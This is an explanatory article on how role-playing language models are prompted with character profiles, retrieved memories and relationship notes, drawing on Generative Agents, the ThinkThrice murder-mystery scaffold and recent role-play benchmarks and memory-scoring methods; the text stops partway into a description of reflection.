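# How profiles, retrieved memories and relationship notes shape what a role-playing language model says and asks

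## What goes into the prompt of a role-playing model

A role-playing language model is a large language model that speaks as a particular character, such as a suspect in a murder mystery, a shopkeeper in a game, a film star or someone's late grandmother. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The prompt is the text the model receives before it writes. Developers can give a model a character by training it further on that character's lines, or by describing the character in the prompt, which requires no further training.

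In *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a survey of role-playing with language models, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that people judge an assistant by its helpfulness and a role-player by its fidelity to the role, and that the two can conflict. For example, a model playing the user's enemy plays the role less well the more helpful it is. The survey also separates personas, which have a few broad attributes such as age, gender and city, from characters, which have a specific history, relationships and states of mind. Characters are harder to play because the model has more details to get wrong.

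People talk to role-playing models for company and entertainment on services like Character.AI and Xingye. Game developers use them for characters that no human player controls. Researchers use them as stand-ins for people. *RELATE-Sim* (2025), for instance, has two of them play the partners in a couple to study how long-term relationships develop.

### A character as the continuation of a text

Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), the model computes a probability for every token that might follow, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The surrounding program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this procedure can produce a character. The program places a passage before the conversation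 that sets the scene as a play script would. The passage introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers, and usually includes some sample lines, each preceded by the speaker's name and a colon. If the text then ends just after that speaker's name, the most likely continuation is what a person of that description would say next.

The assistant that most people meet in a chat window may be a character in the same sense. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that training on raw text teaches a model to simulate all kinds of people, real and fictional, and that later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, role-play needs no special mode, because the model already plays a character by default and the prompt describes a different one.

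Shanahan and colleagues liken the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part beforehand, and they illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but the model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The prompt therefore has to state any fact that must stay fixed, such as a suspect's alibi. If it doesn't state where the suspect was at eleven o'clock, the model will produce a plausible place, and perhaps a different one on the next run.

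The model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so a character's past consists only of the text in the current prompt, and the program must include the profile, retrieved memories and relationship notes every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a current guide for developers, describes the company's interface as stateless by default, which means that a developer who wants a second reply must send the whole conversation again, including the first reply. A beta feature stores the conversation for a few minutes so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The developer can also write the model's earlier lines, and the model still continues from them.

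The scaffold is the software around the model that builds the prompt, saves what happens in the story and, in some systems, checks the output before anyone sees it. A long story doesn't fit in the prompt, so the scaffold keeps a memory store, a record of what the character has seen, said and heard. For each turn, it fetches a few items, called retrieved memories, from the store.

A single sentence is enough for a quick impersonation. If the prompt tells the model it is now a British nobleman, the model will give elegant answers. But according to the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), such prompts mostly produce a style of speech, and the character tends to break over many turns or when the scene changes. This is why developers write longer prompts, with a separate place for each kind of information.

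### What the model knows and what the character may know

A character's apparent knowledge comes from the model's training and from the prompt. Training supplies parametric knowledge, such as how a ship's engine works, what a syringe is for, or how *Hamlet* ends. The prompt supplies the rest, which for an invented character means every fact specific to the story.

A character should know less than the model's training and the prompt combined provide. Its knowledge boundary separates what it could know at a given point in the story from what it could not. A leak is any use of knowledge from beyond that boundary, in the character's speech or choices. Training can cause a leak, as when Hamlet alludes in the first act to the duel in the last. The prompt can also cause one, as when a suspect quotes a conversation held behind a closed door because the scaffold included it in the prompt.

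No part of the model enforces the boundary between what the character knows and what the prompt contains. The model computes its reply from every token in the prompt, and it may or may not follow an instruction stating that the character did not hear something. Many games pass along a scene state, a record of who is present and what each character can see, hear and understand, so that the model "sees more than the character it plays", as Zhang puts it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026). Alternatively, if every stored fact carries a visibility tag listing the characters who may know it, the scaffold can leave out whatever the current speaker should not know.

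### Generative Agents, the source of the pattern

The usual layout of these prompts comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 characters in a small simulated town called Smallville and ran them on gpt3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each character began as one paragraph of description. The scaffold recorded everything the character perceived, scored the records to decide which ones to fetch, and periodically had the model draw general conclusions from them. It saved these conclusions, called reflections, as new memories. When the shopkeeper John Lin met his son Eddy, the prompt contained, in this order, a summary of John, the date and time, what John was doing, what he had just observed (Eddy out on a walk), a digest of his memories about Eddy, and a question about what he would say. A moment earlier, the scaffold had used the same text with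 a different final question to have the model decide whether John should react at all. To make the digest, the scaffold searched John's memories with two queries, one of them about his relationship with Eddy. Park and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed.

### Jubensha and the Sunshine Cruise

Later in 2023, Wu, Shi and colleagues built a scaffold called ThinkThrice (*Deciphering Digital Detectives*) for Jubensha, a Chinese form of the murder mystery party in which each character's knowledge matters a great deal. Each player receives a private script with their character's history, secrets and timeline for the day of the crime. The 1,115 commercial games that Wu and colleagues collected take between one and twenty players, but their experiments used games for four or five.

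One player is the murderer and learns this from their script. The other players, the civilians, do not know who the murderer is. Civilians must answer questions truthfully and in as much detail as they can. Only the murderer may lie, and may also try to frame somebody else. Players cannot see each other's scripts, so they can learn what is in them only by asking.

A host who takes no part in the story runs the game in a fixed order. In ThinkThrice, the host's lines were preset. The host hands out the scripts, then has each player give an introduction, describe their relationship with the victim and account for their movements. The others may question each player after this introduction. Two rounds of open questioning follow. The host then hands out clue cards, and the players question one another for three more rounds before voting in secret. The civilians win if the murderer gets the most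 votes; otherwise, the murderer wins.

The game that Wu and colleagues print most fully takes place aboard the Sunshine, a cruise ship on the East Sea, in June 2222. The victim is Boss Yang, a bar owner with a criminal business, who has come aboard to trade drugs. There are four suspects:

- Mate Zhang, 42, has worked on the ship since its first voyage and supplies Boss Yang with drugs.
- Boatman Wang, 49, looks after the engines. He also buys drugs with Mate Zhang in Southeast Asia, protects him and takes a share of the profits.
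- Dr. Ling, 23, is the ship's doctor and the wife of Wang's son. On the night of the death she crawled through a ventilation duct towards Boss Yang's cabin with a loaded syringe, and found him already dead.
- Secretary Wen, 26, is Boss Yang's closest adviser and means to take over his business. She stole a bottle of poison and a syringe from the medical room that evening.

Wang and Wen are civilians, as their prompts state. Evidently a civilian can have a good deal to hide.

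### The ThinkThrice prompt, slot by slot

For each turn, ThinkThrice fills in a template with seven parts. The table shows what each part contains when the host has invited Boatman Wang to introduce himself.

| Slot | Contents in Boatman Wang's prompt | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Character profile | Name, age, role (civilian), mission (help find the murderer), and his whole script | Stays the same |
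| Game rules | The list of players, the duty of honesty, the murderer's licence to lie | Stays the same |
| Background story | The public account of the ship, the death and the four suspects | Stays the same |
| Current dialogue | The host's request for an introduction, a portrait of Boss Yang and a timeline | Every turn |
| Retrieved memories | Dr. Ling's earlier introduction, and an exchange between her and Wang | Every turn |
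| Relationship note | A line identifying the speaker as the host, who guides the game | With the interlocutor |
| Closing instruction | A request for Wang's reply in a fixed format, then an unfinished line | With the task |

The relationship note describes the character's relationship to the interlocutor, the person the character is speaking to. The note is nearly empty when the interlocutor is the host, but when Wang speaks to Mate Zhang, it describes a partnership in smuggling. In Smallville, this information had been part of the memory digest, and Wu and colleagues moved it to a separate slot in the prompt.

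After the request, the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, roughly "Wang responds to the host's question by saying", and a marker for the answer. The model completes the sentence by continuing the text, and the scaffold takes what follows the marker as Wang's speech.

For a follow-up question, the scaffold uses the same slots in the same order but ends by asking for the question, in the first person, that Wang would want to put to Mate Zhang after seeing his answer. The vote works similarly, with the host's ballot in the slot for the current dialogue and the same closing instruction as for ordinary answers. The model therefore works from the same kind of material whether the character answers, asks or accuses.

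The template's name for the profile slot, "agent summary", is misleading, because the slot contains the character's long script as well as the name, age and mission. Wang's script includes the smuggling, the money and the stranger who once offered to help him get rid of Mate Zhang. The template has no separate section for secrets and doesn't mark which facts Wang would rather keep quiet. In the printed example, the model has Wang admit in his first speech that Mate Zhang's offer tempted him into the scheme. This is correct play for a civilian, because the rules require civilians to be honest. But the murderer's prompt includes the murderer's guilt in the same slot, and the model could recite it from the script. Only the mission and a line or so in the rules permitting lies guide it away from doing so. The prompt for questions also contains the script, so a question can give a secret away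 too.

A model can get the script wrong even when the script is in its prompt. In the script, Dr. Ling knocks on Wang's door at 19:30, just as he is about to go and see Boss Yang. In the model's version, Wang visits Boss Yang first, at 19:40, and finds Dr. Ling knocking when he gets back. To catch such errors, Wu and colleagues added a step that compares a draft answer with the script.

Some of the design reflects the models available at the time. Wu and colleagues ran the games on a version of GPT-3.5, partly to save money and partly because the public version of GPT-4 could then take in only about 8,000 tokens, while the Sunshine mystery alone runs to about 16,000. ThinkThrice and Generative Agents are both old enough that their characters' performance is weak evidence about current models. Zhang's 2026 tests, by comparison, used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

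This prompt layout has stayed in use longer than the models it was first written for. *RELATE-Sim* combines a persona, the context of the scene and retrieved memories with two newer fields, the character's inner assessment of the situation and a short menu of possible actions. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses a profile, observations and recent memories, with separate instructions for speech, actions and reactions. Researchers also still use murder mysteries, now for training as well. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), a language model acting as judge scores the players' introductions, questions and answers, and the training procedure uses those scores as rewards.

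## The character profile and how well the model keeps to it

Boatman Wang's profile came ready-made because the mystery's writers had given each player a script. Most characters have no script, so developers write the profile by hand or have a language model extract it from a novel or a real person's writing. The scaffold can also assemble a profile from the character's own memories and replace it as the story goes on.

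### Writing or extracting a profile

Park and colleagues described John Lin of Smallville in a paragraph of ten statements separated by semicolons, and the scaffold saved each one as a separate memory before the simulation began. The first statement gives his job at the pharmacy and his wish to make it easier for customers to get their medication. The other nine are about his dealings with other people, and none of the ten describes how he talks. He lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, discusses local politics with a colleague, and knows of two neighbours he has never met. Without that last fact, the model could easily have John greet a stranger as an old friend.

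Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, used GPT-4.1 to draft profiles of characters from ten English and six Chinese novels. It wrote a narrative account of each character and then two more structured versions. Annotators checked the drafts against the novels, removed details that GPT-4.1 had invented and corrected the plot. A role-playing model that kept perfectly to an uncorrected profile would repeat its mistakes.

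*PersonaArena* uses ordinary people rather than famous characters, partly because famous characters tend to be exaggerated and models may have memorised them. Its researchers started with public blog posts by about 19,000 people. A language model replaced names, email addresses and home addresses with random substitutes, then inferred each writer's occupation, personality, values, interests and experiences. Filtering left 1,000 profiles, each with a short narrative and a list of facts.

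### Rebuilding the profile from memory

A fixed profile goes out of date if the character changes jobs or falls out with a friend. In Smallville, most prompts therefore contained a summary that the scaffold rebuilt at regular intervals from the character's memory store. To make Eddy Lin's summary, it searched his memories with three queries:

- "Eddy Lin's core characteristics"
- "Eddy Lin's current daily occupation"
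- "Eddy Lin's feeling about his recent progress in life"

The search for Eddy's core characteristics returned records of, for example, his studies in music theory and composition and his work on a new piece. The scaffold listed these records under the question of how one would describe his core characteristics given the statements. The model described him as a music student who loves to explore different styles and wants to expand his knowledge. The scaffold handled the other two queries the same way, in parallel.

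The scaffold joins Eddy's name, age and traits with the three short summaries, without using the model again, and saves the result. Many prompts need this text, so Park and colleagues reused the saved copy until the next rebuild.

Except for the name, age and traits, everything in the summary depends on which memories the search returns. The profile can therefore change with the character's life, which can make it better or worse.

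### The fields of a full profile

John Lin's paragraph is short by current standards. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a profile with seven fields, all written in ordinary language. The paper gives more detail on what each field contains than on its purpose, so the last column of this table is partly an inference.

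| Field | Contents | What it is meant to control |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and appearance | Name, age, gender, occupation, physical features, clothing | Self-introductions, gestures and stage directions |
| Personality and psychology | Behavioural tendencies, typical emotional reactions | How the character takes what happens |
| Abilities, interests and achievements | Skills, hobbies, past successes | What the character can do and tends to notice |
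| Speaking style | Rhythm, tone, formality, favourite words, catchphrases | The wording of each line |
| Social and historical context | Period, surroundings, family background, class | Manners and assumptions |
| Personal history | Formative events, turning points, long-term motives | The reasons behind choices |
| Relationships | Feelings, power and shared history with the others present | How the character treats each person |

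Xu and colleagues allow for more fields where a story needs them. A murder mystery would need one for secrets, which have no separate field here or in the ThinkThrice template. The relationships field also overlaps with the relationship note.

### How much of the profile reaches the reply

A detailed profile can have little effect. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the part of Dr. Selene Orrick, a geologist of alien worlds. Her profile gives her amber eyes, a scar across her nose, a clipped and precise way of speaking, and a habit of mixing scientific terms with vivid metaphors. Asked to write her next line as her party entered a cavern of black crystal, the model had her lead the way, scan the surroundings, identify the place as the source of the signal and tell the others to stay close, all of which any cautious expedition leader could have done.

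Xu and colleagues then trained the same model and had it write out its reasoning before each reply. In the new reply, Selene narrows her amber eyes, touches her scar and announces that the crystals form an artificial grid. This is recognisably her, though mentioning her eyes and scar in one line is a rather mechanical way of being faithful to the character. She also recalls a crystal lattice from a colony called Proxima. Xu and colleagues count this detail as grounded in the profile, but it doesn't appear in the condensed version they print. If it isn't in the full profile either, the model made it up.

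The same researchers also measured the profile's influence token by token. They ran the model twice over the same reply, once with the profile in the prompt and once without it, and compared the entropy of its predictions at each position *t*:

sₜ = H(pₜ⁻) − H(pₜ⁺), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here pₜ⁺ is the model's probability distribution over the next token v with the profile, and pₜ⁻ is the distribution without it. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. The value of sₜ is positive when the profile makes the model more certain, as it might just before a catchphrase, and negative when the profile makes it less certain. A value near zero means the profile hardly changed the model's certainty.

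In 100 examples from a model already trained for role-play, sₜ was at least 0.1 in size at 50.5% of positions and at least 0.5 at only 13.7%. Low values are appropriate at some positions, because words like "the" and "and" needn't depend on who is speaking. The measure also misses some influence, so the percentages are only a rough guide. For example, if a profile changed "Hello" to "Howdy" and the model was equally sure of both, the entropy would stay the same.

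Xu and colleagues used this measure to change the training. In the usual method, GRPO, the model writes several replies, a language model grades them, and the training strengthens or weakens every token in a reply according to that reply's grade. A stock phrase in a good reply therefore gets as much credit as a line only Selene would say. Their variant, RAPO, gives the tokens that the profile affects extra credit in good replies and a smaller penalty in bad ones.

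On CoSER, a benchmark of literary characters, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.3 to 47.7 with the reasoning step and RAPO. Character fidelity, the part of the score closest to keeping to a profile, rose only from 37.4 to 37.5. With the reasoning step and ordinary GRPO, it fell to 34.5. Fidelity rose more in the smaller Qwen3-4B, from 35.7 to 39.3. It also rose in Llama-3.1-8B, but slightly more with ordinary GRPO than with RAPO.

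### Testing for facts that nobody has mentioned

A model can easily use a profile fact when the other speaker has just asked about it. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would bring up the right part of a profile unprompted. Many earlier tests included a description of the scene, which can hint at the part that matters. Their test gives the model only the profile and a stretch of dialogue ending with the other speaker's latest line, and the model writes the next line. The dialogue is about nine turns long in Chinese and eleven in English.

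They divided the task into four abilities and tested three of them by changing one thing at a time:

- *Anchoring* is the ability to work from the profile instead of from what the model remembers about a famous name. The test replaces the names in the profile and the dialogue with aliases and checks whether the character still behaves the same way.
- *Selecting* is the ability to pick the part of the profile that suits the moment. The test keeps the dialogue and either removes the situation-specific parts of the profile or replaces them with their opposites.
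- *Bounding* is the ability to stay within what the character could know. The test replaces the interlocutor's last line with a question about the future of the plot, or about something outside the character's world.
- *Enacting* is the ability to turn all this into a natural line. It has no test condition of its own, so the researchers graded a sample of the replies from the other tests again, for coherence and naturalness.

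Each ability has 200 English and 200 Chinese items and two scores from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1-mini gave the scores as a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

Wang and colleagues print one case from *Tom Sawyer* in full. Tom has to whitewash a fence as a punishment and is tricking his friend Ben into begging for the job. Ben offers him a whole apple, and the model must write Tom's answer. The stage directions in the dialogue repeatedly describe Tom as pretending, and a model could continue the trick from those alone, so the test is less strict than it sounds.

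### Does a list of traits flatten a character?

One profile format in the test lists Tom's core traits, such as "mischievous", "clever", "adventurous" and "resourceful". Wang and colleagues object that such a list does not indicate when each trait applies. The model then blends them, and Tom talks in the same cheeky voice to Aunt Polly, Huck Finn and Becky Thatcher, whom he loves.

Their alternative describes the character by situation. Tom's profile still has core traits, each with a sentence of explanation, but adds entries called facets. One facet covers chores and other dull duties. It gives his role (trickster, negotiator), his mood (playful, sly), what he does (feigns enjoyment and gets others to take over the work) and what he cares about (fun above obedience). It also gives the period of his life to which it applies and a few cue phrases, such as "boring chores" and "exclusive opportunity",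 that help the model match the facet to the conversation. The prompt then instructs the model to determine who the character is, choose the facet that fits the dialogue, stay within what the character knows, and write the line.

Wang and colleagues compared this format, MRPrompt, with a plain narrative profile and with a card that lists traits and a few scenes under headings. The table shows average scores for five of the twelve models. The researchers did not report card results for the two large models.

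| Model | Narrative | Card | MRPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.91 | 7.00 | 7.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.11 | 7.18 | 7.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.95 | 7.91 | 8.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.08 | not reported | 8.07 |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.11 | not reported | 8.13 |

There is some evidence for the complaint about flat profiles. One of the scores for selecting compares the model's replies under the real profile with its replies under the reversed one. In English, all seven small models scored lower on this with the card than with the narrative. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 7.97 with the narrative and 6.72 with the card. Turning a story into fields and traits seems to lose some of the information about how Tom behaves in different situations.

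The evidence that facets solve the problem is weaker. All seven small models had their best average with MRPrompt, and its prompts were shorter than the narrative ones, so extra length doesn't explain the gain. But on that same English score for selecting, three of the seven did worse with MRPrompt than with the plain narrative. In the two models that Wang and colleagues examined part by part, most of the improvement came in anchoring and enacting. The two large models in the table gained almost nothing, which suggests that a strong model can already work out from a story when each trait applies. If so, facets are most useful to developers who have to use a small model.

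Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of a few hundredths in the scores mean little. They checked the model judge against only one bilingual annotator, who had also helped design the grading rules. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.88, depending on the metric and the language. The judge also gave higher scores than the annotator, with English replies averaging 9.54 for coherence compared with the annotator's 8.06.

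To correct for this, the researchers fitted a straight line for each score and language: human score = a + b × judge score. For one of the two English bounding scores, a was 5.016 and b was 0.277, so a judge's grade of 1 became 5.3 and a grade of 10 became 7.8. Corrections like this narrow the gaps between results, so a small gap in the table may reflect a larger one in the judge's raw grades.

In one case from *A Tale of Two Cities*, Charles Darnay has to promise to keep his real name secret, a request that ought to trouble him. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model, wrote a polite and untroubled vow with all three profile formats. With MRPrompt, it at least kept track of what the promise was about, whereas with the card it had Darnay promise to keep the other man's secret.

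### Drift

A character can also follow its profile at first and gradually depart from it. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café in Smallville, began the simulation planning to hold a Valentine's Day party. Other characters suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These ideas had little to do with her own interests, but she rarely refused one. When somebody later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

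Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer politely, made their characters too cooperative. They also noticed that one character, Mei Lin, would greet her husband formally and end by telling him that it had been good to talk to him, as always.

Rebuilding the profile may have made things worse, though Park and colleagues didn't test this. Once Isabella agrees to a Shakespeare reading, that goes into her memory store, where a later search for her core characteristics can find it. The new summary can then describe her as a lover of literature, and her next prompts will include that description. A fixed profile would at least keep her original description in the prompts.

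Klaus Mueller, a sociology student writing a paper on gentrification, also seems to have picked up his neighbours' interests. In an interview after the simulation, he said he was interested in "local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature", among other things. John Lin's business is medication, his colleague Tom Moreno likes to discuss local politics, and another student, Wolfgang Schulz, composes music mathematically.

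People pick up interests from their friends, and a story in which nobody changed would be dull. But Isabella's case looks like drift because she took on almost anything anyone proposed, whether or not it suited her.

The best recent source of measurements from longer conversations is *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models played 100 characters. Each model continued an existing conversation of up to 50 turns for ten more turns, and three people rated the result from 1 to 5. Average scores for role consistency, which includes drift, ranged from 3.09 for CoSER-70B, a model trained on literary characters, to 3.56 for a model that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, scored 3.37 and 3.38. Under the grading rules, a 3 means the character keeps its basic outline but stays flat.

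In one conversation, CoSER-70B played Batman fluently at first, then began echoing the user's tone, and ended up sounding like a general-purpose assistant. The ratings don't show how soon such drift begins, because each rating covers ten turns and also counts other faults.

### Scoring a whole session

Zhang and colleagues graded whole sessions because some faults don't show in a single reply. For example, a character might end every reply to an upset user with a question about what happened. Each reply looks attentive on its own, but ten in a row show that the model is following a template and ignoring the answers.

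In their automatic test, a second language model plays the user. After ten turns, a model judge (Gemini-3-Flash) receives the character's profile, any earlier dialogue and the session to be graded. It grades four qualities separately, each starting at 3 out of 5, and raises or lowers a grade only on explicit evidence. The table lists the main reasons for a deduction, and its last column shows how often the judge put two models in the same order as human raters did, where guessing would give 0.50.

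| Quality | The judge deducts when the character ... | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role consistency | fades into a generic AI tone, contradicts its own motives, gives up its position when provoked, or uses its catchphrases erratically | 0.67 |
| Human-likeness | repeats a sentence pattern, switches emotions abruptly, preaches, or takes jokes literally | 0.77 |
| Contextual coherence | forgets or contradicts earlier facts, or keeps returning to a settled matter | 0.73 |
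| Interactive ability | leaves every new topic to the user, rushes or stalls the plot, or leaves the user nothing to reply to | 0.83 |

In the formal description of the method, the judge only identifies which criteria apply, and a formula does the rest:

score = clip(b + Σ w, 1, 5)

Here b is the starting score and each w is the positive or negative weight of a criterion that applies. The clip keeps the total between 1 and 5. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues print are simpler. The judge has to write about 150 words of reasons and then choose a whole number itself. The researchers repeat this three times and average the results.

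Three annotators produced the human ranking by holding 50-turn conversations with five models, each playing eight characters. The judge agreed with them least on role consistency, the quality that matters most for a profile, and its scores there were off by an average of about 1.3 points, a third of the scale. Grading whole sessions still helped a great deal. Agreement on role consistency fell from 0.67 to 0.63 without the detailed criteria, and to 0.43, which is worse than guessing, when the judge also had to grade one reply at a time.

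Running the judge more often wouldn't fix this. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with new sessions and gradings, a model's average score hardly moved (standard deviation of about 0.06 or less). The judge's disagreements with people are therefore mostly systematic. The judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest average among the existing models, 4.35, but people gave it 3.24. People preferred Doubao-1.5-pro-character, a model built for role-play, and gave it 3.38, while the judge gave it only 3.96.

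Zhang and colleagues explain this as self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour writing that resembles its own. Their results fit that explanation only loosely, because the judge was a Gemini model but ranked Gemini-3-pro below Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. The judge ranked all four general-purpose models above all four existing role-play models, so a bias towards the style of general assistants seems more likely. That would be a problem for judging role-play, because slipping into an assistant's voice is one of the faults the judge is supposed to catch.

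A flawed judge can also distort training when developers use its scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on recorded pairs of better and worse sessions, and another on fresh sessions that the judge graded during training. The judge scored the second model higher, at 4.46 to 4.28, but people rated the two about equally, at 3.35 and 3.37. Most of the second model's extra score seems to reflect this particular judge's biases.

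*PersonaArena* tries to cancel out such biases by using several judges. The model under test plays the main character in a social scene, and Qwen3-32B plays everyone else. Three judges (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2) then grade eight qualities, including knowledge of the persona, personality, emotional expression and coherence of behaviour. The final grade is normally the average of the three judges' grades. If their grades for a quality differ widely, a fourth model sets the final grade after reading each judge's grade, reasons and supporting excerpts from the scene.

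The combined grades had a correlation of 0.683 with human ratings. Qwen3-32B on its own reached 0.669, so the other two judges and the referee added very little. Qwen3-32B alone did better than the panel on four of the eight qualities, contrary to the paper's statement that the panel agreed better with people on all eight. As before, agreement was weakest on a quality close to consistency. The panel's correlation with human ratings was only 0.419 for coherence of behaviour, one of the four qualities on which Qwen3-32B alone did better.

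Both tests also give a character fairly little chance to drift. In Zhang and colleagues' automatic sessions, the simulated user is told to behave like a lazy person who sends 10 to 20 words at a time and seldom starts a new topic. The judge is supposed to deduct points when a character gives in to provocation, but a user like this will rarely provoke one, or press ideas on it as Isabella's neighbours did. In *PersonaArena*, the program that runs the scene tracks whether the main character has shown its background, personality, values, interests and experiences. The scene ends once the character has shown most of them, so a character that would have lost its personality twenty turns later still gets full marks.

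## How past dialogue is selected and recalled

Both a rebuilt profile and anything a character says about its past depend on which memories the search returns. Park and colleagues give the example of asking a character, Isabella Rodriguez, what she is passionate about these days. When the prompt contained a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborations and about keeping the café clean and organised. When it contained a few relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about events like the Valentine's Day party.

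### Saving and searching

Each record in a Smallville character's memory store is a short sentence. After a morning at the café, Isabella's store might contain records that she is setting out the pastries, that Maria Lopez is drinking coffee while studying for a chemistry test, and that the refrigerator is empty. Each record has two timestamps, for when it was created and when the scaffold last fetched it. The store also holds the character's plans.

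A search for matching words would miss a lot. A question about exams ought to find the chemistry test, even though that record doesn't contain the word "exam". An embedding model therefore converts each record into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The scaffold converts the query in the same way and compares the two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

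cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the result, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

What a character recalls depends on the query as well as the stored records. When John Lin met Eddy, the scaffold searched John's memories with two queries, one about their relationship and one about what Eddy was doing. For Eddy's reply, it searched Eddy's memories for his relationship with John and for anything related to John's last line. In ThinkThrice, the query is whatever the character has to respond to, such as another player's question.

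A query can also lead the search to the wrong memories. In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells a companion character that they feel low today. A similarity search finds an old remark that the user likes to be alone when upset, so the character withdraws. The search misses the job interview the user has been nervous about, because the records of the interview don't resemble "I feel low today".

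### Scoring the memories

The Smallville scaffold ranked memories by adding three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last fetched the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the scaffold saves the record. The prompt describes 1 as purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 as extremely poignant, like a break-up.
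- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the query.

These numbers have different ranges, so the scaffold first rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1 across the memories it is comparing:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

The formula allows for different weights, but Park and colleagues set them all to 1. The prompt then gets the highest-scoring memories that fit.

Suppose Maria runs into her crush, Klaus Mueller, the day after inviting him to the party. The scaffold selects from three memories. The ratings of 2 and 8 are the model's own for similar events in Smallville, and the other inputs are hypothetical.

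| Memory | Recency (raw → rescaled) | Importance | Relevance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria tidied her room, 2 hours ago | 0.990 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.3 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maria invited Klaus, 24 hours ago | 0.887 → 0.65 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.8 → 1.00 | 2.65 |
| Klaus described his research, 72 hours ago | 0.697 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.6 → 0.60 | 1.10 |

The invitation scores highest by a wide margin, as it should. The other two memories score nearly the same, even though Klaus's research is clearly the better one to bring up. This is because rescaling exaggerates a small difference in recency. At a decay of 0.995 per hour, the recency score takes about 138 game hours to fall by half. But after rescaling, the most recently fetched memory always gets 1 and the least recently fetched always gets 0, whether they were fetched three days or three hours apart.

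A memory's score also depends on which other memories it is compared with. Without the invitation, Klaus's research would score 2.00 and the tidy room 1.00. Recency is measured from the last time the scaffold fetched a memory, so memories about a subject that comes up often keep a high recency score, which falls if nobody mentions the subject.

Wu and colleagues used a simpler rule in ThinkThrice. Each player has a separate database, and the scaffold fetches the five records most similar to the current event. This alone improved the players' answers about one another. The rule ignores importance and recency. Ignoring importance makes some sense in a murder mystery, where a dull remark about the time can disprove an alibi. It is riskier to ignore recency, because if a suspect changes their story, both versions resemble a question about it and the rule doesn't favour the later one.

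Neither rule checks whether the character could know the item. *Staying In Character* (2026) points out that this question is separate from relevance and that visibility tags can address it.

### Doubts about the importance rating

Most retrieval-based memory systems still score their records with the Smallville formula, according to Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*. Importance is probably the least certain part of the formula, because that number is only the model's estimate.

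*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's rankings with people's choices. GPT-4o proposed and ranked three outputs for each step of a character's thinking, including the importance ratings. Eight software engineers then picked the best output or wrote their own. For importance ratings, their choice matched GPT-4o's top-ranked output 29.3% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected from guessing among three.

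This doesn't show how far apart the ratings were, since someone who preferred a 5 to a 6 would count as disagreeing. Only one person judged each case, so we also don't know how often the engineers would have disagreed with each other. The mismatch may still be real, because the original prompt has the model rate how poignant a memory is, while the engineers judged whether an output helped the character reach its goal. For example, a party's starting time isn't poignant, but a guest needs to remember it to attend.

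Better importance ratings may not improve behaviour much by themselves. When Gao and colleagues replaced only the importance estimator and ran ten new social events, DeepSeek-v3.2 improved on all five measures of behaviour, by 0.02 to 0.22 on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o got slightly worse on four of them.

### Reflection

Some questions require a conclusion that no single record contains. Park and colleagues asked Klaus which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he chose Wolfgang, his dorm neighbour, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories, although the two had only met in passing and had never had a deep conversation.

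Reflections are meant to fill this gap. The scaffold adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total passes 150. Events rated 2 would take 76 records to get there, and events rated 8 only 19. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day. Each round has four steps:

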